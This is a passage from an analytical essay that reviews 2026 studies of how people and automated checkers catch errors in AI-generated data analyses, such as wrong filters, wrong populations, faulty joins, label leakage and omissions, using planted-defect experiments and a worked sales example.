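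The account may also say only "average spend per customer", which fits both the right query and the wrong one, so the manager would have to ask which customers it covers. Similarly, "total March orders" leaves unclear whether the total includes refunds. Adding "including refunds" would leave the error in the result but give the manager something to object to. We can therefore separate the effect of an error from the effect of not mentioning it. A 2026 study of defects planted in a notebook provides some evidence on what happens when reviewers can read the faulty filter.

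## Whether reviewers catch a wrong filter once it is written down

Reviewers may miss wrong filters and wrong populations because such errors are hard to judge, or only because nobody tells them that the AI made a choice. The three explanations imply different effects of writing the filter down. If reviewers react to the size of a number, mentioning the filter should make no difference as long as the result stays believable. If they miss whatever is hard to follow, they should rarely miss a filter they can read in one line. If they overlook what is absent, writing the filter down should make the error much easier to catch, although a reviewer might still accept the filter as part of the plan.

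A clean test would show two groups of reviewers the same wrong result from the same wrong filter and mention the filter to only one group. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is a study in which people reviewed two documents with planted defects, including a wrong filter stated in plain words.

### Eight planted defects

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. Each participant spent 30 minutes building a model with an AI agent, then had another 30 minutes to do two reviews without AI.

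Both reviews concerned the same request from a product manager, who wanted to know which groups of employees were and were not adopting Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether its use was related to the time people spent in meetings and on email. Participants first received a written plan for the analysis, with the question "Is this a good plan?", and edited it with tracked changes. They then received a notebook, a document that combines text, code and output, and were asked to write the next prompt for the AI, including their criticisms. They could run the code but did not have to.

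The researchers planted five defects in both documents, where anyone could read them in the text:

- The analysis dropped every row with no days of Copilot use. Those rows are the comparison group, and without them nobody can calculate an adoption rate.
- It measured adoption only by the number of days on which an employee used Copilot, although the data also had counts of Copilot actions in Teams and Outlook.
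- It grouped employees only by department, although the data also gave their seniority.
- It treated a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion, and the notebook then read cause and effect into it. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together.)
- It presented the correlations to the product manager's audience as a bar chart.

The notebook also had three defects that a reader could find only by checking a claim against the evidence:

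- An automatic axis made the bars for three correlations look dramatically different, although all three were within 0.005 of zero.
- The code did not match its description. It selected three columns that it never used, and it lacked a cleaning step that the text described.
- The correlations came out at about −0.005, which means no relationship, but the write-up only explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant.

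| Planted defect | Raised in plan | Raised in notebook | Raised in both | Raised in either (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters dropped (wrong filter) | 12 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Single measure of adoption | 9 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Grouping by department only | 10 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Arbitrary threshold with a causal reading | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable chart | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Misleading axis | not in plan | 3 | – | 3 |
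| Code that does not match its description | not in plan | 0 | – | 0 |
| Near-zero result never reported | not in plan | 0 | – | 0 |

The "both" column follows from the published counts. Twelve people raised the filter in the plan and five raised it in the notebook, but only 14 different people raised it, so three must have raised it in both.

Participants had two chances to notice the defects that appeared in both documents, so the fairest comparison uses the notebook alone. There, 20 people raised the five stated defects in 28 of 100 opportunities (28 percent) and the defects that needed a check in 3 of 60 (5 percent). The gap is still large, but the two sets of defects differ in many ways besides how openly they appear.

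The counts are rough. With 20 people, a count of 14 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, and a count of zero with a rate as high as 17 percent. One author graded all the reviews and accepted a catch only when it matched the participant's written words, so anyone who noticed a defect but didn't write it down counted as missing it. Every participant saw a flawed plan and a flawed notebook, so the study has no false-alarm rate. None of the eight defects was a wrong join key or a fan-out, so the study can't show whether reviewers catch a written-down wrong filter more easily than a faulty join, which is the main prediction of the view that some operations are harder to check than others.

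### Why so many people saw the filter in the plan

The planted filter is the same kind of error as counting only buyers in the worked example. The exclusion was stated in the plan but not in that query, and 12 of 20 people objected.

The size of the result could hardly have alerted them. The filter removed 519 of 10,500 rows, or about 5 percent. In the notebook, the average for every department was close to 2.2 days of Copilot use a week. If 2.2 was also the average over all the remaining rows, putting the 519 zeros back would give

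2.2 × 9,981 ÷ 10,500 ≈ 2.1

Nobody has an expected range that includes 2.1 but excludes 2.2. The plan also had no results, yet the filter was the defect that most people raised there. The strict version of the expected-range rule can't account for this.

The request probably helped readers catch the wrong filter. The manager had asked which groups were not adopting Copilot, so a reader could see that the filter conflicted with the question. Readers could also see the conflict when the AI tested a single price although the question had named a whole range. Participants in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* also pointed out explicit flaws more often than missing elements. It is less clear whether reviewers would catch a filter that conflicts only with a company rule, such as one that keeps refunds the rule excludes.

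Some of the stated defects are omissions too. The plan correctly grouped employees by department but ignored seniority. Twelve people still raised this, probably because seniority was in their list of columns. This fits the idea that people can find an omission when something in front of them shows what is missing.

Before anyone can calculate an adoption rate, they also have to decide how many weeks without Copilot use make someone a non-adopter. The filter obscures this decision, and the researchers' answer key doesn't address it. The columns hold weekly figures, so a row probably stands for one employee in one week. An employee who didn't use Copilot one week may have used it the next, in which case dropping the row removes a week without use rather than a non-adopter. The description of the data also gave the range of active days as 1 to 7, so a reviewer who took it literally would have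 thought there were no zeros to drop.

### Why so few saw the same filter in the notebook

Only 5 people raised the filter in the notebook, possibly because some reviewers had already objected to it in the plan. Of the 12 who had, 9 did not mention it again. They may have felt that one correction was enough, or used the prompt to raise new problems.

But participants did repeat other objections. Of the 10 who objected to the grouping in the plan, 7 did so again in the notebook, and 5 of the 9 who objected to the single measure of adoption repeated that objection. A reluctance to repeat themselves would therefore explain the drop in objections to the filter only if it applied mainly to the filter.

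The format of the notebook is the other likely reason. In a plan, a filter is one step in a short list that an editor reads line by line, while in a notebook it sits near the beginning, followed by code, tables and charts. Grouping by department is visible in the output because every department has its own average, but dropped rows are not visible unless the reader compares the number of rows before and after. This is a guess that the study did not test, but it could explain why people who knew about both problems mentioned the grouping again and not the filter.

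Reviewers may also read prose more readily than code. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists verifying an AI agent's work consulted its written account 50 times and its code 31 times. But this can't fully explain the drop in the study by Ma and colleagues, because they class the filter as a defect that anyone could read in the notebook's text.

The two tasks differed in other ways. Participants edited the plan but wrote a prompt about the notebook, and writing a prompt tends to make people choose the few changes they most want. The notebook had more defects to divide their attention. It also came last, after more than an hour of surveys and work, so some participants may have been tired.

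Reviewers who had not raised a defect in the plan noticed it in the notebook at about the same rate for all three of the most-caught defects. Two of 8 noticed the filter, 3 of 11 the single measure and 2 of 10 the grouping. Low rates are unsurprising, since these people had already missed the defect once. But the similar rates suggest that the filter was not especially hard to notice for people who had not already seen it, and that the drop comes mostly from people who already knew about it.

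The drop could be partly chance. Nine people raised the filter only in the plan and 2 raised it only in the notebook. If reviewers were equally likely to raise it in either document, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. The safest conclusion is that between a quarter and three-fifths of these reviewers objected to a written-down wrong filter on any one reading, and that the figure of 14 out of 20 depends on giving them two chances.

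### Stated choices that people accepted

The threshold was just as easy to read as the filter, but only 5 people objected to it. A reader could see that the analysis would treat any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion. To object, the reader had to know that 0.3 is an arbitrary cut-off, or that two things can move together without one causing the other. Readers could not find the error by checking the manager's request, because it did not mention thresholds.

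The 15 people who let the threshold pass had it stated in front of them, which counts against the idea that reviewers miss errors only because nobody states them. Some of them may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, since the actual correlations were so close to zero that the rule never came into play. But 16 of the 20 left the threshold alone in the plan, where they had no results to show whether the rule would matter.

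The bar chart of correlations shows how much the catch rate can depend on reviewers' interests. Four people objected to it in the plan, and four different people objected to it in the notebook. Ma and colleagues report that designers concentrated on visuals and on why the analysis was worth doing, product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, and data scientists and software engineers turned first to the method. Whether such a chart is an error is partly a matter of taste, which may also explain why nobody objected to it both times.

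Reviewers can therefore accept a stated choice because they lack the knowledge to object or because they don't think it is worth raising. They are often more likely to catch a wrong filter than a wrong statistical rule, because many filters concern people and dates that a manager understands. But they might treat a filter with a technical justification more like the threshold.

### Claims that nobody compared with the evidence

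None of the 20 participants pointed out that the code lacked the cleaning step described in the text. The unused columns were harmless, but omitting a cleaning step could change a result. Participants could read and run the code, but the study does not show how many did.

Reviewers didn't need to read any code to notice that the interpretation never mentioned the near-zero result. The correlations were in the notebook's output, a little above the interpretation. Everyone missed this omission, whereas 12 people noticed the missing breakdown by seniority. One difference is that the list of columns prompted people to think of seniority, while the interpretation discussed correlations at length and so may have felt complete.

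An experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people do better when they examine one claim at a time. Ninety people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten statements about visits to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four statements were wrong. In two, the AI had misread a correct result, for instance by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher". In the other two, the code lacked a filter. According to one, email accounted for 45 percent of traffic among visitors aged 45 to 70, but the code had calculated the share for visitors of all ages.

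Each participant saw the statements in one of three forms:

| What participants saw | Average rating of the six correct statements | Average rating of the four wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statements alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The statements with code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The statements with the analysis steps, and conflicts marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. They could judge a claim only by whether it sounded right, and the wrong claims sounded plausible. People who also saw the code rated the wrong statements far lower than the correct ones, but their average rating of 0.03 for the wrong statements means they were undecided as a group. One participant commented that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations".

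The last row of the table provides little evidence about whether people notice a missing filter unaided, because the system had already marked the wrong claims and the conflicting steps in red. The ratings mainly measure whether people believe a warning. Showing the steps without the red marks would have been a better test of whether people notice the error themselves.

The ratings also don't isolate filters, because Law and colleagues averaged the four wrong statements together. Anyone who looked at the output could see that 1,844 is less than 2,000, but the missing age filter was harder to catch because the reader had to notice that the code had no line about age. The results still show that reviewers can use a written description of the population. The phrase "aged 45 to 70" gives them something to look for in the code, whereas "45 percent of traffic" would not.

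The task may explain most of the difference from the study by Ma and colleagues, in which there were no catches. Law and colleagues highlighted one sentence at a time and asked whether it was accurate. Reviewers in the study by Ma and colleagues had to decide for themselves which of the notebook's many sentences to check.

### A model that predicted its own label

The most serious error in the study occurred in the earlier part of each session, when participants worked with the AI agent. Ma and colleagues adapted a take-home assignment that the company had used to hire data scientists. The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave the company, using data on meetings, email and other work habits. The agent was GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026.

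The data did not record who had left. The instructions said so and asked participants to deal with the gap, for example by simulating a label, the column that a model learns to predict. When the researchers gave the assignment to the AI in a single prompt, it tended to build the label from the same columns it then used to predict that label. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

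Suppose the AI adds up the after-hours work and meeting hours of 1,000 employees and labels the 100 with the highest totals as having left. If it then trains a model on the same two columns, the result is worthless, because the model can get almost every employee right by relearning the labeling rule, although nobody in the data is known to have left. Removing the total from the inputs does not help as long as the two columns remain. A sound alternative is to build the label from one period and predict it from an earlier one, although the label would still be a guess about who leaves.

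Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of those notebooks contained leakage. Accuracy in the notebooks with leakage looked excellent, typically above 90 percent, and none of the 11 participants noticed the problem. Leakage was only slightly less common among the experts (4 of 6) than among the novices (7 of 9). Only two of the 20 participants, both data scientists, showed that they had noticed leakage or deliberately avoided it.

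An accuracy above 90 percent should have been suspicious, because it is hard to predict from calendar and email data who will quit. The expected-range rule works only if the reviewer has an upper limit in mind. People who have never built such a model may not have one, and may worry only about low accuracy. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven data scientists before designing a tool for supervising AI agents. Some of the scientists didn't inspect each intermediate step and relied on the AI unless the output seemed wrong, and an excellent score doesn't seem wrong to a reviewer with no upper limit in mind.

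Accuracy is also misleading when few people leave. In the invented example, a model that predicts everyone will stay is correct for 900 of 1,000 employees, or 90 percent. A reviewer needs to know how accurate a useless model would be before judging whether a result is too good.

Like a fan-out, this error cannot be found by checking each line separately. Defining departures by after-hours work may be reasonable for a simulation, and after-hours work may be a reasonable input for a prediction. The mistake appears only when a reader compares the label's definition with the list of inputs, which may be many lines apart. The result therefore supports the view that people miss errors that are hard to follow, although leakage is neither a join nor a grouping error.

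Sometimes the written account doesn't mention leakage at all. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a manuscript on protein interactions that didn't disclose that a model's predictions for the test data had been added to the training data. An expert who traced the predictions through the code found the leakage unmistakable.

Participants in the attrition task were told about the missing label, but in interviews afterwards 8 of the 20 could not say whether the data had one. Nine participants had started by pasting the instructions into the AI agent, so they could have passed on the warning without taking it in. Reading more carefully did not guarantee understanding either. One designer kept reading while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

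This part of the study is weaker evidence about ordinary review than the results on planted defects. Participants were directing the analysis and had only 30 minutes for an assignment that normally allowed several days. Those who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood their notebooks better but finished less. The researchers also chose the task because the AI reliably made this mistake on it, so 11 out of 15 is not the general rate of leakage in AI-written analyses.

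### When the AI writes the problem down

Newer language models often mention a flaw in their own analysis without fixing it. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code that predicts which children reported to a child-welfare hotline will be reported again. The agency had investigated some of the cases and offered those families services, which can lower the chance of another report. Deciding whether to investigate requires an estimate of a child's risk without an investigation, and a predictive model trained on all the cases will underestimate that risk for children whom the services helped. One remedy is a filter that limits the training data to cases the agency did not investigate.

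Five models from September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, received the task with no hint about this problem, and their code handled it correctly in 23 percent of responses. In another 57 percent (86 of 150), the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not correct it. The same mismatch occurred in 40 percent of responses to a similar healthcare task and 14 percent of those to an employment task. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of responses used a suitable method.

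In such a case, a reviewer can find the wrong population stated in the explanation, unlike the sales manager in the worked example. Zhang and Coston's study had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many would act on that information. In one response, the model described its predictions as the risk under past screening practices, but a county official would still have to realize that the decision depends on a different risk.

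An AI can also state a choice and argue for it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. One of the decisions was which farms the assessment should cover, according to *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026).

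The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They accurately recalled most of their decisions afterwards, so they had not overlooked the choices. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured deference, not missed errors. The agent gave the best honest case for its option, and following a good argument can be reasonable. But the result makes it less likely that reviewers will judge a population independently just because it is stated as a choice. If an AI argued just as well for a wrong population, some reviewers might remember the choice, defend it and never find the error.

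## Whether automated checkers miss the same errors as people

Comparing the errors that people and programs miss gives a second way to test the three explanations, because a good argument for the wrong population may persuade a tired or hurried reviewer but doesn't affect a program that counts rows. If a program finds an error in the same query, data and result that a person approved, the person had the information needed to find it but didn't use it. We would expect this if people glance at a believable number or cannot follow a join. If people and programs both miss an error, the likelier reason is that nothing they were given reveals it, for instance because nobody wrote down that the company leaves out refunds.

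When a program finds an error, we know the information needed to find it was available, but a program that misses an error may simply have no rule for it. Language models, which now check many analyses, also have their own weaknesses.

### Four checks on the worked example

An analyst could run four simple checks on the invented company's query:

- Add up the spending that the query counted and compare it with the $700 in the accounts.
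- Count the orders that meet the query's conditions, then count the rows with an order after the joins.
- Test whether the join key is unique, meaning that each value appears only once in the table that the query joins to the orders.
- Look at the number by which the query divides.

| Case | Total ($) | Orders before and after joins | Key unique? | Divisor | Checks that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
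| Correct query | 700 | 9 and 9 | yes | 10 customers | – |
| Refund kept (wrong filter) | 800 | 10 and 10 | yes | 10 customers | total |
| Only buyers counted (wrong population) | 700 | 9 and 9 | yes | 6 buyers | divisor |
| Average per order (wrong grain) | 700 | 9 and 9 | yes | 9 orders | divisor |
| Orders joined to parcels (fan-out) | 970 | 9 and 11 | no | 10 customers | total, row count, key |
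| Orders matched on account number (wrong key) | 700 | 9 and 9 | yes | 10 customers | none |

None of the four checks catches more than two of the five errors. All four miss the wrong key, because it only moves spending between customers. To catch it, a check would need to compare each customer's spending with another source or include the rule that orders should be matched on the customer number.

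The row count and the key test need only the data. Checking the total also requires a trusted figure that excludes refunds. If the accounts department's figure for March was $800 because it included refunds, the check would pass the wrong query and fail the right one. Similarly, a divisor of 6 looks wrong only to someone who knows that the question covers all ten registered customers.

The two checks that need only data can still miss a fan-out, which would pass both if every order had gone out in one parcel. The grain rule from Karayannidis avoids this because it depends on the table descriptions, not on the month's deliveries. False alarms are also possible, since extra rows do no harm in a query that only counts distinct customers.

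### Eight kinds of planted error

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, by Venkat and Anjali, tests a larger set of checks. Their company's system answers questions about databases and scores each answer. Depending on the score, it shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, answered 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark. The researchers then planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to agree with the wrong result.

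Fixed rules check for four of these errors. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, judges the other four.

| Planted error | Checked by | Withheld with the error | Withheld before the error | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table that does not exist | rule | 100% | 35% | 39 of 39 |
| Join on columns that share few values | rule | 100% | 37% | 38 of 38 |
| Placeholder such as −1 used as a real value | rule | 100% | 40% | 36 of 36 |
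| Number in the text that is not in the results | rule | 100% | 40% | 36 of 36 |
| Date filter shifted by a year | model | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong aggregate, such as average for sum | model | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
| Reversed sort order or comparison | model | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Half the rows or one column left out | model | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

The fourth column gives the baseline, which is the share of these answers that the system withheld when they were correct. That share was between a third and two-fifths, often because the text included a remark that the data did not support. Withholding 75 percent of the answers with errors therefore doesn't mean that the system noticed 75 percent of the errors. For wrong aggregates, the system had withheld 23 of the 60 correct answers. After the researchers planted the error, it withheld 26 of the other 37, or 70 percent. The counts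 also imply that it no longer withheld four of the original 23 once they were wrong.

The rules' perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the planted errors fit the rules' own definitions. The researchers made the faulty joins from columns in which less than 85 percent of either column's distinct values appeared in the other, and the rule flags exactly those joins. It would miss both faulty joins in the worked example, because the account numbers are the same ten numbers as the customer numbers, and every order number in the parcels table also exists in the orders table.

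The system did much worse on mistakes that GPT-5.1 really made than on planted ones. It withheld 43.7 percent of the wrong answers and 35.7 percent of the correct ones, a gap of eight percentage points. Withholding answers at random would produce no gap. Venkat and Anjali conclude that planted errors overstate detection in real use. Their labels are a weak point because another model decided which answers were correct, and a rebuilt version of that labeler raised GPT-5.1's measured accuracy on the same run from 72.9 to 82.6 percent.

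The system's most useful signal was how many results agreed when it asked the model the same question five times. But a model can misread a question the same way every time. On the Spider benchmark, at least four of the five results agreed in 40 of the 73 cases where the answer was wrong.

The paper describes a case of this from a government organization's records of hazardous materials. A user asked how many pounds of water the organization used each year. On repeated runs, the model added up figures from the tables for annual storage reports. The tables existed, the query had no joins, and every number in the text came from the data. But those tables gave the weight of products that list water as an ingredient, while the organization's expert defined usage as the water contained in what it had issued. Calculating that required different tables and the ingredient percentages from safety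 data sheets. No rule could have flagged the first answer until the expert stated that definition, and a reviewer who didn't know it would have had little reason to object.

### Checks that run during the analysis

Language models can also check SQL directly for errors, but older ones were poor at judging joins. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, six models from 2024 and early 2025 identified none of the queries with the wrong type of join, and between 24 and 58 percent of those with the wrong join condition. When a wrong join type drops rows, the loss is easier to detect by counting the rows in the output than by reading the code.

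RADAR, the system that *Fail Loudly* presents, uses the output. The model submits each step in a fixed format, for example a query together with the names of its input tables, and RADAR records what the step returns. Before running a step, it compares the step with those records and rejects it only if the two conflict:

- *A filter on a value that does not exist.* If the model filters on "United States" and the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns the list. It does so only after it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down.
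- *A join with no key.* One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. Another agent combined them without saying how to pair the rows and got 25 rows, which looked like a normal table. RADAR asks for a pairing rule, or for confirmation that the model wants every combination.
- *An empty result.* If a join or filter returns nothing, RADAR reports on the values and keys involved and leaves the model to decide, since an empty result can be correct.

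In another task, an agent without RADAR used an inner join that ran without trouble but lost a whole year of data. RADAR has no rule specifying which years an analysis needs, but in the run with RADAR, the model inspected its data, the recorded output showed the gap, and the model repaired the analysis. The same evidence was available to the agent without RADAR, but it didn't look at it.

Yan, Deng and colleagues compared their system, RADAR, with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR made 289 silent errors, 29 percent fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It also left fewer tasks unanswered, 24 compared with 84, so the reduction in silent errors did not come from refusing to answer.

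The two systems differ in more than their checks, so comparing RADAR with and without its parts better shows what the checks contribute. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks, and to 409 without the initial search through the source files, which gives the model relevant rows and passages to start from. Showing the model the right data seems to have mattered at least as much as checking its steps.

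As a share of delivered answers, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent, but errors of scope or selection, which would include most wrong filters and populations, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. Faulty joins and other transformations leave traces that a program can test for, such as 25 rows where there should be five, but a filter that keeps the wrong customers usually leaves none.

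### Omissions that no system caught

In one study, a wide range of AI systems missed the same omissions in research papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The eleven systems tested included versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini from the first half of 2026 and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because different models caught different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

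All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's disclosures about preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion.

The study did not include human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have missed the same seven errors. It also did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't match one of the 100 errors were justified. Litvak also doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so there is no catch rate for omissions as a group.

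These seven errors suggest that people and automated checkers can miss the same error even when the evidence needed to catch it is available. The refund rule in the worked example exists only inside one company, but the custom of disclosing all measures is public, and the models' training data must contain thousands of such disclosures. The systems probably had the knowledge they needed and did not apply it.

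A study of medical notes separates the two possibilities more clearly, because the checker had access to the missing fact. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one sound note and one in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered. A language model read the consultation transcript and judged each note. Across eight versions of the judge, it ranked the flawed note below the sound one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

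Rewording the instructions and taking several votes hardly helped. It helped more to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. This caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the sound ones. A version that did everything in one step caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent, so both versions still missed most of the notes with an omission.

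People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that people miss the same errors as models.

A model could write most of a checklist from the wording of the sales manager's question, but the refund rule would be on the list only if someone had added it.

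### People and software on the same errors

No published experiment appears to have given the same AI-written data analyses to people and to programs and compared what each missed by type of error. The nearest thing is Anderson's 2004 thesis on spreadsheets, which Aurigemma and Panko summarize. It tested 11 auditing programs on the same 15 planted errors that 65 people inspected. These are some of the results:

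| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Omitted variable | 58% | 18% |
| Sum that includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

Some people missed the number stored as text because it looks like any other number on the screen, but a program can test its type. People did better on the omitted variable, because understanding what the spreadsheet was for helped them more than any rule helped the programs. Almost no person or program found the faulty lookup. Among the errors that students had made naturally, by contrast, software was weakest on the same kinds as people.

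Current AI models can find some errors that experts overlook. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. The audit found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings taken at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 hertz. The two file names appeared in separate documents. Ma and colleagues planted a similar mismatch in their notebook, between the code and its description, and none of their 20 reviewers reported it. Comparing two documents line by line is tedious for a person, so the evidence here suggests that reviewers missed these errors because of limited attention.

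However, the models did not replace the experts. On a second benchmark, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had found independently. The 12 confirmed defects are only those the audit found, so the number that both the models and the experts missed is unknown.

Seeing the finished analysis can weaken a check. *VADE* (2026) compares two ways of checking analyses in finance and law. In one, a second worker derives the answer from the evidence without seeing the original analysis. In the other, an inspector gets the same evidence along with the analysis. Of 133 defects that the independent derivations had exposed, the inspector found 57 percent and entirely missed 32 percent. Fixing 29 of the 42 missed defects required changing the main conclusion. The paper's explanation is that an inspector tests whether each step holds, so a consistent analysis passes. The comparison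 favors the independent derivations because it includes only errors that they had found.

### Supplying what the checker lacks

If automated checkers miss some errors because they lack the evidence, supplying it should help mainly with those errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues found this pattern in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), where they planted 357 errors in recent papers. On astrophysics papers, a reviewing system that always retrieved the cited sources caught 46.7 percent of the misquoted citations, while no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. The advantage disappeared on machine learning papers. The researchers attribute this to the models already knowing that literature better.

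The evidence a checker lacks about a company's data is often a definition. Pillai proposes a program that enforces approved definitions. It compares every join with a list of permitted ones, confirms that the query applies every required filter, and requires averages and counts per order to count distinct orders. If a query fails, the model gets the list of failures and up to three chances to revise it or decline to answer. In the worked example, these checks would reject the match on account numbers, which passed all four simple checks, and would detect the missing condition on refunds. But the tests of Pillai's system score it with the same checks, so neither the program nor the tests would detect a mistake in a definition.

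Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, measured how many errors such rules let through. On two invented company databases, the rules rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a separate set of questions. In a final test of 80 questions, the system returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to questions that the data could settle were correct. The 13 errors were answers to questions that the system should have declined or asked the user to clarify. Before this test, Lee found and removed phrases in the system's rules that could only have come from the test questions, so the test was not fully independent of the system's development.

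*SQLens* (2025) combines both types of check in a similar way, using the database to find structural and value errors and a language model to find queries that don't fit the question. A program that has only the data can detect a fan-out, a filter on a value that does not exist, or the rows that an inner join has dropped. If it also has the company's definitions, it can detect the forgotten refunds, the wrong key and the amounts in cents.

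Automated checkers can catch only some wrong populations and wrong grains. The manager in the worked example asked for spend "per registered customer", so a model that reads the question could flag a divisor of 6 or 9. If the manager had asked only for "average customer spend", all three divisors would be reasonable and would pass any rule about joins and filters, and someone would have to ask the manager which figure they wanted.
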